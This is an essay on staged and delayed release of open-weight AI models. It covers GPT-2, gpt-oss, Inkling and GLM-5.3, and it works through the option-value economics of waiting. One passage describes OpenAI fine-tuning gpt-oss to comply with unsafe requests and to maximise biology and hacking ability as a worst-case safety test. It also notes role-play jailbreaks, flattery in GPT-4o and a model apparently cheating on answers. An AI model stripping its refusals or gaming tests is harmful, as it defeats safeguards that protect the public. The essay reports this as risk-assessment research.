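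In November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and published the largest model. By then other groups had released larger language models, but OpenAI kept to its plan partly to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

The main criticism was that withholding the model achieved little because other people could build it. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich with no funding, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish his own version on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He changed his mind after talking to researchers, but two master's students at Brown University published their own version in August. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and noted that neither student had worked on language models before. They argued that releasing the weights would help people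 detect machine-written text.

So OpenAI's delay kept a model of this kind from the public for about six months, not nine. The students had also rebuilt GPT-2's unpublished training data, and Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported that people were still downloading the dataset close to 500,000 times a month.

Releasing the model in stages produced research on detection and persuasion that would probably have come later with a single release in February. But the forum monitoring was nearly useless as a test of the largest model, because nobody on those forums had it.

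### OpenAI's attempt to misuse gpt-oss

A hosted stage can show how a model fails for ordinary users and how people try to misuse it, but not what an attacker would do with altered weights, because nobody outside the developer has the weights yet. Hosted fine-tuning gives better evidence of this, since it lets users alter the model's behavior through further training. Casper and colleagues note that a developer using it to rehearse an open release would usually not want to block harmful training data, because the aim is to see realistic misuse. But the attackers the developer most wants to observe have good reason to avoid a service that records what they do.

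The alternative is for the developer to act as the attacker. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could before publishing it in August 2025. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train an existing model further but couldn't build one as good from scratch.

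They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely:

1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities held up.
2. For biology, they trained it to search the web while it worked. The material included existing sets of biology questions and laboratory procedures into which another model had inserted mistakes for gpt-oss to find.
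3. For cyberattacks, they gave it a computer terminal and 264 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden piece of text.
4. They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's hosted model o3.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

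| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss compared with open-weight models | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | About the same as Kimi K2 | One point better |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 | Worse |
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | No clear difference | Worse |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab procedures | Clearly better | Worse |
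| Average of four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search | About the same |

The altered model still did worse than human experts at finding errors in lab procedures, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for that.

The cyber training raised the model's score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error, and the score stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking itself. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably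 couldn't.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either area. This contributed to the decision to publish.

OpenAI didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models in the same way, so its study probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. But a determined attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did, because OpenAI used a fairly small training set with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and gave the model only basic tools. Later attackers will also have methods that nobody knew in August 2025.

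*Deep Ignorance* also helps explain the disappointing result for data filtering in gpt-oss. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets to roughly half their size, then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model trained without that cut, and found no clear effect on biology scores. *Deep Ignorance* removed every flagged document, a far stronger measure than halving a dataset, so OpenAI's comparison is poor evidence against thorough filtering.

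Despite these flaws, the study set a better standard than testing only the model as released, which looks safe because it refuses nearly all dangerous requests. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

### Inkling and Thinking Machines' policy

Thinking Machines Lab has since reported a similar exercise. On 15 July 2026 it published Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights that accepts text, images and sound. It set out its release policy two weeks later.

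The policy asks whether the model is safe and whether the "ecosystem" is ready, meaning whether software makers, security teams and others have defences in place. At each step the company intends to choose the most open option that the evidence supports. Thinking Machines Lab gives each kind of early access its own purpose:

- Defenders use the hosted model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get it, as Anthropic's partners did with Claude Mythos Preview.
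- Vetted defenders fine-tune it to build protective tools.
- Vetted safety researchers get access to its internal workings, so they can find out how it fails.
- The public uses it under monitoring, so the company can see what kinds of misuse to expect once the controls come off.

The stages don't have to end with open weights, but they can. The company might host a model for a year and then publish its weights because the defences had improved, even though the model hadn't changed.

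Thinking Machines tested Inkling for compliance with harmful requests and for dangerous abilities, and fine-tuned it to see the worst it could do. The company also gave early access to four outside organisations, including FAR.AI, which tested whether the model would help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) concludes that the model added no material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It acknowledges that Inkling sometimes complied with harmful requests framed as role-play, and recommends that businesses add their own filters.

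Inkling skipped most of the policy's stages. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported on launch day that the full weights were already on Hugging Face and that customers could fine-tune the model on Tinker, Thinking Machines' hosted service. The public therefore got monitored and unmonitored access at the same time. Inkling-Small, a smaller model, followed the policy more closely. The company previewed it on Inkling's launch day, held back the weights for testing, and published them on 30 July, the release date given in its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026).

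Skipping stages was defensible for Inkling because it was well behind the best hosted models. As a result, we can learn something from Inkling about testing before release, but very little about whether a developer can learn enough from monitored public use to change its mind.

### Comparing each release with what is already public

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both gave heavy weight to marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Measuring this is sensible because withholding a model protects nobody if an equally dangerous one is easy to get.

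Comparing a new model's risk only with that of models already public has a serious flaw. Suppose developers release any model that scores up to 3 points higher on a test of dangerous abilities than the best public one. After ten releases, the best public model could score 30 points higher than at the start, even if every developer followed the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should consider absolute risk too.

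A developer's own earlier releases can also make its next one look like a small step, as happened with GPT-2. OpenAI said it was more inclined to release the largest version because the gain in credibility over the 774-million-parameter version was small, at 0.19 points. The gain over the 355-million version was 0.84 points, but most of that had already come with OpenAI's release of the 774-million version in August.

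### Proposals for tying openness to tests

Several proposals would base the choice of stage on test results. They agree on much, but Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, want government AI safety institutes to develop common standards with outside experts. Tse and colleagues instead propose a scheme of green, yellow and red zones that developers would apply themselves.

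| Proposal | What would justify open weights | What happens in between | What happens if the risk is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues | Demonstrated safety under shared standards | Downloads for credentialed researchers, and closed environments where others can experiment without getting the weights | Most people may never get access to some models |
| Tse and colleagues | Green zone: risk stays broadly acceptable even after someone removes the safeguards | Yellow zone: staged release, vetted access, or an API while the developer assesses the weights | Red zone: the developer suspends release and evaluates again |
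| Thinking Machines Lab | Evidence about both the model and society's defences | Monitored API, hosted fine-tuning and vetted access | The developer holds the model back until the evidence changes |

The zones set a lower dividing line for open weights than for a hosted model with the same abilities. Tse and colleagues reason that a hosted service can exclude some users, while open weights reach everyone at once, including well-funded teams that can retrain the model. The developer therefore has to judge the most capable version anyone could make. Z.ai, which helped write the scheme, used a middle stage for GLM-5.3, letting vetted security partners test the model before publishing its weights.

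Özcan and colleagues compare vetted downloads with medical databases such as the UK Biobank, which share sensitive data only with approved researchers who meet security standards. The comparison works for research but leaves out many other people who benefit from open weights, such as a farmer who runs a model on an offline phone or a dissident who can't safely apply for access. Özcan and colleagues accept excluding these people from the most dangerous models, but would leave most models open.

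### Stages that are too short

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* says that there is no standard length for a stage and that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Moonshot's API-only stage for Kimi K3.1 Pro was due to last at most twelve days.

Suppose a serious kind of misuse turns up on a hosted service at random, about once every 60 days. The chance of seeing at least one case is 18% in a twelve-day stage and 99% in a nine-month stage. The true chance for a short stage is probably even lower, because if the developer has announced when it will publish the weights, an attacker can avoid being monitored by waiting twelve days.

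A developer has a reason not to promise a release date, because an attacker is less likely to wait for weights that might arrive in a year or never.

Stages can also be too long. Thinking Machines Lab argues that stages have to move quickly enough for what defenders learn to stay relevant. In December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best hosted one. If its developer had held it back for nine months, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, people would have spent much of that time studying a model that other models had overtaken.

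### Commercial pressure

A developer may want to publish for reasons unrelated to its tests. For example, Özcan and colleagues mention that free weights can raise demand for the developer's other products. According to Fortune (2026), Thinking Machines doesn't plan to make money from Inkling and earns its revenue from Tinker, where customers pay to fine-tune models. A popular open model could bring Tinker more customers.

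Commercial incentives can also discourage release. Fortune notes that Meta, once a leader in open models, has turned more towards closed ones that customers would pay for. A company that earns money from hosted access can keep a model at the API stage indefinitely and describe this as caution. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the motive is profit or safety, although OpenAI did cite safety when it postponed gpt-oss in 2025.

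*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. Testers who depend on the developer for access may hesitate to publish embarrassing results, and a board would remove that worry. But the developer would still decide whether to go on to the next stage.

### Leaks during the early stages

Stability AI offered Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022 before releasing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* reports that the weights leaked twelve days later, which ended the staged release before the company chose to.

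Solaiman and colleagues recognised in 2019 that more partners find more faults, but that each one adds a chance of a leak or a hack. If that chance is 0.2% for each recipient, the chance of at least one leak or hack is 63% with 500 recipients and 0.8% with four. A developer can avoid most of this risk by letting partners use the model on its own servers, as OpenAI did for some of its GPT-2 research. Only partners whose work requires the weights, such as those studying a model's internal activity, need to receive them.

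### No agreed point at which to stop

After GPT-2, Solaiman and colleagues called for principled ways to decide when to release a model. Seven years later, developers have no shared rule. Tse and colleagues say nobody has set out risk thresholds specific to open weights, and Thinking Machines Lab has promised to publish its stop conditions later. Zhang says British and American government bodies recognise withholding weights as one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear procedure for acting on that.

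Better tests may still leave doubt about whether a model is safe. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In February 2026, Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could still release that model and tighten its safeguards if the worry proved justified. A developer with the same doubt about an open-weight model couldn't tighten safeguards on copies already downloaded, so it should need stronger evidence before release.

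A developer can at least write down, before testing, which results would stop it from releasing the weights. For example, it might decide to keep the weights on its servers if a maliciously fine-tuned version troubleshoots lab procedures as well as experts do. OpenAI came close to this with gpt-oss, because it had set its High threshold before the tests. But OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged the result itself.

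## The option value of waiting

A developer that postpones an open release can still publish the weights later, but it can't take them back once they are published. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping such a choice open. This value can make waiting the better choice even when an immediate release would do more good than harm on average. Waiting also has a downside, so it is worthwhile only if the developer might learn something that changes its decision, or if other people use the time to prepare.

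### Forests, roads and factories

The idea comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions to develop wild land. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) retells their example of a planner who could keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to loggers. A forest that is kept can still be logged later, but nobody can restore an ancient forest once it is cut. If the planner doesn't yet know how much people will value the forest, losing the chance to decide later is a real disadvantage of logging now.

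In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) reached a similar result for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners who replace each uncertain benefit with its average make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gave the argument in symbols. In slightly simpler notation, let *D* be the later value of developing the land and *F* the later value of the standing forest, both unknown today. A planner who will learn them before choosing can take whichever turns out larger. A planner who won't learn anything has to take whichever is larger on average. With E for the average over all possible outcomes, the option value is

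E[max(*D*, *F*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*F*])

Economists also call the option value of waiting "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It is never negative, because a planner can always ignore the new information. It is zero if nothing the planner could learn would change the choice.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later built a theory of business investment on the same reasoning. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, describes a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now. Next year the price will change to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now yields an expected profit of $300 in today's money. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises means losing a year's sales, but it raises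 the expected profit to $386. The flexibility is therefore worth $86, and the usual rule of investing whenever the expected profit is positive gives the wrong answer.

In the same example, if the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the sales lost by waiting would outweigh the chance to avoid a bad investment. A firm may also be unable to wait, for instance if a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the general rule that a firm should commit only when the cost of waiting exceeds the expected value of the information gained.

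Fisher compared the environmental and business versions of option value and found them formally equivalent. In both, waiting has value only because the decision maker expects to learn something and will still be free to act on it.

### A release decision in two periods

Suppose a developer has finished a model and thinks there is a 10% chance that publishing the weights would be dangerous. It can publish now, or wait one period and find out. The numbers below are purely illustrative, in arbitrary units:

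- *b* = 10, the benefit people get from the weights during the first period
- *B* = 40, the benefit they get afterwards
- *p* = 0.1, the chance that the model is dangerous
- *H* = 200, the harm a dangerous model does if the developer publishes it

Publishing now is worth *b* + *B* − *pH* = 10 + 40 − 20 = 30. A developer that waits loses the early benefit *b* but publishes only if the model is safe, which is worth (1 − *p*)*B* = 36. Waiting is therefore better by 6, even though publishing now is better than never publishing.

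Subtracting one expression from the other shows that waiting wins when

*p*(*H* − *B*) > *b*

The left side is the expected saving from learning the truth. With probability *p*, the developer avoids the harm *H* but gives up the later benefit *B*, so the expected saving is 0.1 × 160 = 16. The right side is the 10 the developer loses by waiting. Fisher's formula also gives an option value of 16. Subtracting the 10 leaves 6, which corresponds to Pindyck's $86.

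| Chance that the model is dangerous | Value of publishing now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48 | 39.6 |
| 6.25% | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 10% | 30 | 36 |
| 25% | 0 | 30 |

Below 6.25%, the developer should publish immediately. Between 6.25% and 25%, publishing would do more good than harm on average, but the developer should still wait. A developer that considers only whether the benefits exceed the risks would publish too early in every case in that range.

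### Imperfect tests and other developers

A real developer can't count on learning the truth, or on its competitors waiting too. Let *s* be the chance that waiting reveals a real danger, and *r* the independent chance that someone else releases an equivalent model in the meantime. Assume for now that the tests never give a false alarm. The delay then prevents harm only if the model is dangerous, the developer finds out, and nobody else has released an equivalent. Waiting wins when

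*s*(1 − *r*)*p*(*H* − *B*) > *b*

With perfect tests (*s* = 1), the expected saving is 16 × (1 − *r*), which drops below the 10 needed to justify waiting once *r* passes 0.375. If the tests catch only half of real dangers (*s* = 0.5), the saving is at most 8, so waiting isn't worthwhile even without a competitor. David Krueger argues that current tests can't show a model to be safe, which means that *s* is below 1. In this example, *s* must exceed 0.625 before learning alone can justify waiting.

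False alarms make waiting even less attractive. If the tests caught every dangerous model but also wrongly flagged one safe model in six, the developer would lose an expected 0.9 × 1/6 × 40 = 6, enough to cancel the whole advantage of waiting.

Even if there is always more to learn, this kind of argument justifies a further delay only when the expected saving exceeds the loss from waiting. Suppose *s* = 0.8 and there is no competitor. The first wait is worthwhile because it has an expected saving of 12.8 and a loss of 10. If the tests find nothing, the chance of danger falls from 10% to about 2.2%. A second, equally thorough wait would then save only about 2.8 and lose another 10, so the developer should publish. The argument leads to endless delay only if the developer loses nothing by waiting. In Pindyck's more general version, a firm in that position never invests, however profitable the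 project becomes. A developer that sees no value in open weights would likewise never find a reason to release any.

The developer must also be willing to change its mind. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), on how companies adopt AI, cites a warning from management research that a series of decisions isn't automatically an option. An option requires a credible right to act later, a limited downside and a meaningful decision at the end. A developer that has announced a date for publishing its weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, meets the last condition only if it is prepared to break that promise.

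### Learning and preparation

Delay can help even a developer that learns nothing new about the model, because other people can use the time to reduce the harm. Software makers might fix the flaws that the model could exploit. Suppose such a developer publishes at the end of the wait regardless, but better defences have cut *H* from 200 to 80. With no competitor, waiting is worth 40 − 0.1 × 80 = 32, which is more than the 30 from publishing now. The defences have to bring *H* below 100 to make up for the lost early benefit.

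Learning and preparation reduce harm differently. A developer that learns its model is dangerous keeps the weights to itself, whereas preparation makes it less harmful to publish them. The two can also work together:

| What happens during the wait | Value of waiting (publishing now is worth 30) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 |
| Tests catch half of real dangers | 28 |
| Defences cut the harm to 80 | 32 |
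| Tests catch half of real dangers, and defences cut the harm to 80 | 34 |
| Tests catch every real danger | 36 |

A developer that delays release needs to know whether it is waiting to learn more about the model or to give defenders time to prepare, because the two call for different work. To learn more, it has to test the model or let others test it. To help defenders prepare, it has to make sure they know what is coming and check that their protections are in place. If it leaves the weights on its servers for a year and does neither, it may bear all the drawbacks of waiting and get little of either benefit.

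Competitors also affect the two differently. If a competitor releases an equivalent model before the defences are ready, the full harm of 200 is possible again, and waiting for preparation alone is no longer worthwhile once *r* passes about 0.17. But defences that are ready in time also protect people against the competitor's model, whereas knowing that one's own model is dangerous doesn't stop a competitor from releasing another.

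*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) similarly separates learning from preparation, and it distinguishes two kinds of learning. People can learn about a technology by waiting, as time passes, or by doing, as they use it more. OpenAI learned about GPT-4o's flattery by doing, and could then go back to the previous version. With open weights, learning by doing requires releasing the weights, which the developer can't reverse.

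For technologies that grow gradually, Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a speed limit, a cap on growth in each period that the regulator adjusts as information arrives. They prove that such a cap gives society the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company has privately learned. The cap is hard to apply to open weights because a single upload takes access from limited to unlimited. A regulator could more easily limit how much more capable each new release may be than the last.

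It is uncertain how much preparation a given delay allows. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines this for a leading AI company that slows its development to do safety research. In one scenario, the company's final model would, without protection, be about 57 times as hazardous as the proposed limit allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. If the company devotes all its computing to this research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole job takes about 17. If the research were half as productive, it would take about 34 months, more than the 30 the scenario allows for the company's entire development. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, and the scenario relies on the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Open-weight developers face the same uncertainty when they assume that a few months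 will give defenders enough time.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about preparation. In its game between a developer, a defender and an attacker, giving the defender early access was the best strategy at every penalty for delay examined. But the inputs came from a panel of language models, so the result is better evidence for the general case for preparation than for any particular length of delay.

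### When better information favours acting sooner

For an all-or-nothing decision, the prospect of better information favours the more flexible choice. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved that if keeping the choice open is best when little information will arrive, it remains best when more will arrive. Someone who has made the irreversible choice can't use the information, so only the value of waiting can rise. In the release example, increasing *s* never makes waiting worse.

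The result can reverse when the choice is a matter of degree. Epstein considers a person who divides her wealth among three periods. Money she spends now is gone, so saving is the flexible choice. Before the second period, she will get information about how well her investments will do. Expecting this information can lead her to save less, because it will help her make better use of whatever she saves. She can therefore expect to be better off later and can afford to spend more today, even though saving more would give her more to invest when the information arrives.

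Which effect is stronger depends on her relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value to her as she gets richer. If it is below 1, the prospect of better information makes her save more. If it is above 1, she saves less and so chooses less flexibility. At exactly 1, the prospect of better information does not change how much she saves.

The general test behind this result is how the value of one more unit of flexibility varies with what a person will later believe. Better information spreads those beliefs out, so an estimate that would have stayed at 10% moves towards 0% or 100%. If the value is a convex function of the beliefs, meaning that its graph curves upwards, the spread raises the average value and the person keeps more flexibility. If the graph curves downwards, she keeps less.

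Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found a similar condition for a product whose use may cause damage later. Expected scientific progress justifies cutting back use earlier only if "prudence", which measures how strongly uncertainty makes people save, is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. For the utility functions in Epstein's savings example, this again means a relative risk aversion below 1. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the preference for flexibility holds more widely than economists had recognised, but agrees that it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

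Publishing a particular model's weights is close to an all-or-nothing choice, so Epstein's first result applies and the prospect of better tests strengthens the case for waiting. Choosing how capable a model to publish this year, however, is a matter of degree. A developer that expects much better tests next year might reasonably publish a somewhat stronger model now, because those tests will make a serious mistake with the next model less likely. The option-value argument is therefore more useful for deciding on a single release than as a general case for openness or caution.

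### What the two-period example leaves out

The example adds up everyone's gains and losses, so a gain of 10 to a software company cancels out a loss of 10 to the patients of a hacked hospital. It also assumes that the developer cares equally about both. Suppose instead that the developer receives all of the benefit but bears only 10% of the harm. A dangerous model then gives it a benefit of 40 and a harm of 20, so it would publish even if it knew about the danger, and finding out beforehand is worth nothing to it. It would wait only if it bore more than 70% of the harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) makes a similar distinction between a private laboratory, which counts only part of the harm, and a planner, who counts all of it. This is a good argument for making developers liable for harm, or for giving someone else a say in the decision.

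The example also treats *p* as known. In practice, experts might give estimates anywhere from 1% to 20%, with no good way to choose between them. Waiting is worse than publishing by 8.4 if the true figure is 1%, but better by 22 if it is 20%. A developer that wants to minimise its largest possible loss from choosing wrongly would therefore wait. If the estimates ran only from 1% to 10%, publishing would be worse than waiting by at most 6, so the same developer would publish.

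Commey's much more detailed welfare calculation, which compared four release policies while varying thirteen uncertain inputs, had a related problem. Keeping the model under the developer's control was best in 7.7% of cases when the inputs varied over narrow ranges and in 32.3% when they varied over wide ones. These percentages, which aren't probabilities, show how far the conclusion can depend on the ranges the analyst picks.

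Averages can also obscure extreme harms. A 0.1% chance of a harm of 20,000 and a 10% chance of a harm of 200 both have an expected harm of 20, so publishing is worth 30 in either case, yet many people would consider the first gamble far worse. One could give catastrophes a much larger *H*, but if *H* is big enough, even a one-in-a-billion risk justifies waiting, and the decision then depends on a probability that nobody can estimate.

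Finally, the example treats the lost early benefit *b* as something society can easily do without. But for some people the harm from delay is permanent, as for a farmer who loses a harvest to a disease that the model could have identified.

### Precaution when harm is irreversible

Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) offers two principles for cases like these. The Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, which puts the option-value argument in legal form, holds that regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should give something up to keep the ability to prevent it. The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against the worst case, and addresses two of the gaps in the two-period example. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), Sunstein justifies it partly by people's failure to appreciate the expected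 value of truly catastrophic losses, and partly by the difference between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they aren't.

Neither principle requires regulators to stop everything that might go wrong. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) rejects a version that would regulate activities even without evidence that significant harm is likely, because it "leads in no direction at all". Inaction also creates risks, so a regulator who applied that version consistently would have to forbid inaction too.

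Acting and waiting can also both cause irreversible losses. Sunstein's main example is climate change. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, which is a reason to cut emissions early, but the money spent on cutting them can't be recovered either. The irreversibility of a release therefore doesn't settle whether to delay it, because the developer also has to consider who would suffer a permanent loss from the delay. A loss can also be irreversible without being serious, and Sunstein gives the example of losing a wisdom tooth.

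Some losses are hard to put on a scale of benefits and harms. Sunstein argues that people who object to the extinction of a species mean that it is unique and that no sum of money is the same kind of thing, not just that it would be expensive to replace. A similar objection would apply to the two-period example if its totals set the sexual abuse of children against cheaper office software. Sunstein concludes only that a single number misdescribes such losses, not that they are infinitely bad or that nobody may weigh them. A developer could meet part of the objection by listing these harms separately.

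American environmental law offers a practical way to handle irreversible decisions. Before a federal agency builds a road through untouched land, for example, it has to publish a statement discussing any resources the project would irreversibly commit. A similar rule for open weights could require developers to publish, before release, their estimates of the benefits and harms, what they might learn by waiting longer, and what defenders still need to do. The estimates would be rough, but outsiders could challenge them while the developer could still change its mind.

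*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also calls for carefully comparing costs and benefits instead of committing to openness in advance. It describes publishing the weights of a model that can create weapons of mass destruction as irresponsible. Option value adds little in that case, because a developer that already knows the model is that dangerous doesn't need to wait for further tests before deciding to withhold the weights. Only much better defences could justify publishing them later.

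## Whether one developer's delay keeps the choice open

A developer that holds back its weights controls only its own model. If a rival publishes an equally capable one next month, the public gets the benefits and the harms anyway. The argument for holding back therefore needs four premises:

1. Nobody can undo a release.
2. Waiting brings better defences, or knowledge that could change the decision.
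3. No equivalent open-weight model appears in the meantime.
4. People gain more from the wait than they lose by it.

Copies of WizardLM-2 survived even though Microsoft withdrew it within hours, which is good evidence for the premise about release. The other three premises can hold for one model and fail for another. In 2026, two developers held back models that were unusually good at hacking, which tested those three premises fairly directly.

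### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it off general sale, as Chmura recounts in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026). Anthropic considered it the first model that could build a sophisticated attack on software from start to finish by itself. It gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find flaws before attackers had anything similar. The case tests whether one company's restraint keeps an ability out of general circulation, although it wasn't a delayed open release, because Anthropic doesn't publish its models' weights.

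A hosted rival caught up with Mythos in about three weeks. On 30 April, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had succeeded on 71.4% of its hardest hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos, according to Digital Today. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute took this as a sign that the advance wasn't limited to one family of models. But GPT-5.5 ran on OpenAI's servers, where OpenAI could filter requests and close accounts, so anyone who wanted the same ability without supervision had to wait for open weights.

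In July, open-weight models still seemed far behind the leading hosted models at cyberattacks. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into attacks, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, while the leading hosted models reached it 20 times on average. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 attack steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading models, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites the ExploitBench result as a sign that the alarm about open models may exceed the threat.

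The gap soon narrowed when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of further testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got early access in controlled environments. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI says this is the first time they know of that a Chinese lab has publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights. Z.ai released the weights around the end of August, just under five months after Anthropic's announcement.

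Z.ai had made GLM-5.3 entirely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June. Another well-funded team could have tried similar training on GLM-5.2. So by August, Z.ai could withhold the results of its latest training but not the model it had started from. An early release can make later restraint less effective because it gives everyone else a better starting point.

### How GLM-5.3 compared with hosted models

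Several organisations tested GLM-5.3, and their results agree fairly well. Anthropic published its tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives the counts behind its main comparison. The security firm Irregular built simulated attacks from real incidents. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports on these attacks and on CAISI's estimate.

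| Test | GLM-5.3 | Hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: building working attacks on software flaws | 50 of 410 attempts (12%) | Mythos Preview: 56 (14%) |
| Z.ai: finding known flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Z.ai: turning flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 76.5% |
| Irregular: attacks with many stages | 3 of 13 completed at least once | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, on a similar but not identical set |
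| CAISI: hacking ability overall | Strongest open-weight model so far | About four months ahead |

In Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 did about as well as the model that Anthropic had restricted in April. The difference was six successes in 410 attempts, which could easily be due to chance. By the time GLM-5.3 matched that model, hosted models had improved. GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Mythos 5, a later model, at finding flaws, but well behind it at building attacks.

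Anthropic sells a competing product, so it has an interest in the answer. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which has no such interest, also found a large jump. On 30 October it rated GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Irregular's scenarios required the model to choose a route through a network, coordinate steps that depended on one another, and recover when something failed. GLM-5.3's result was the best Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, adds that Irregular had seen hosted models begin the same progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. For long attacks, open-weight models may therefore lag hosted ones by closer to eight months than four.

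Irregular also found that remembered code may have raised some of the scores. In one set of tests, its staff planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Much of the original code was in the model's training data, and recalling it contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. GLM-5.3 may therefore do worse on a company's private software than on well-known public projects. Hosted models also draw on remembered code, so this affects estimates of what all these models can do more than the comparison between them.

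### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in important software through Project Glasswing. Z.ai reported that testing with GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). The flaws affected Android, Windows and macOS, and Z.ai's partners included two universities and security firms such as Qi An Xin, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026).

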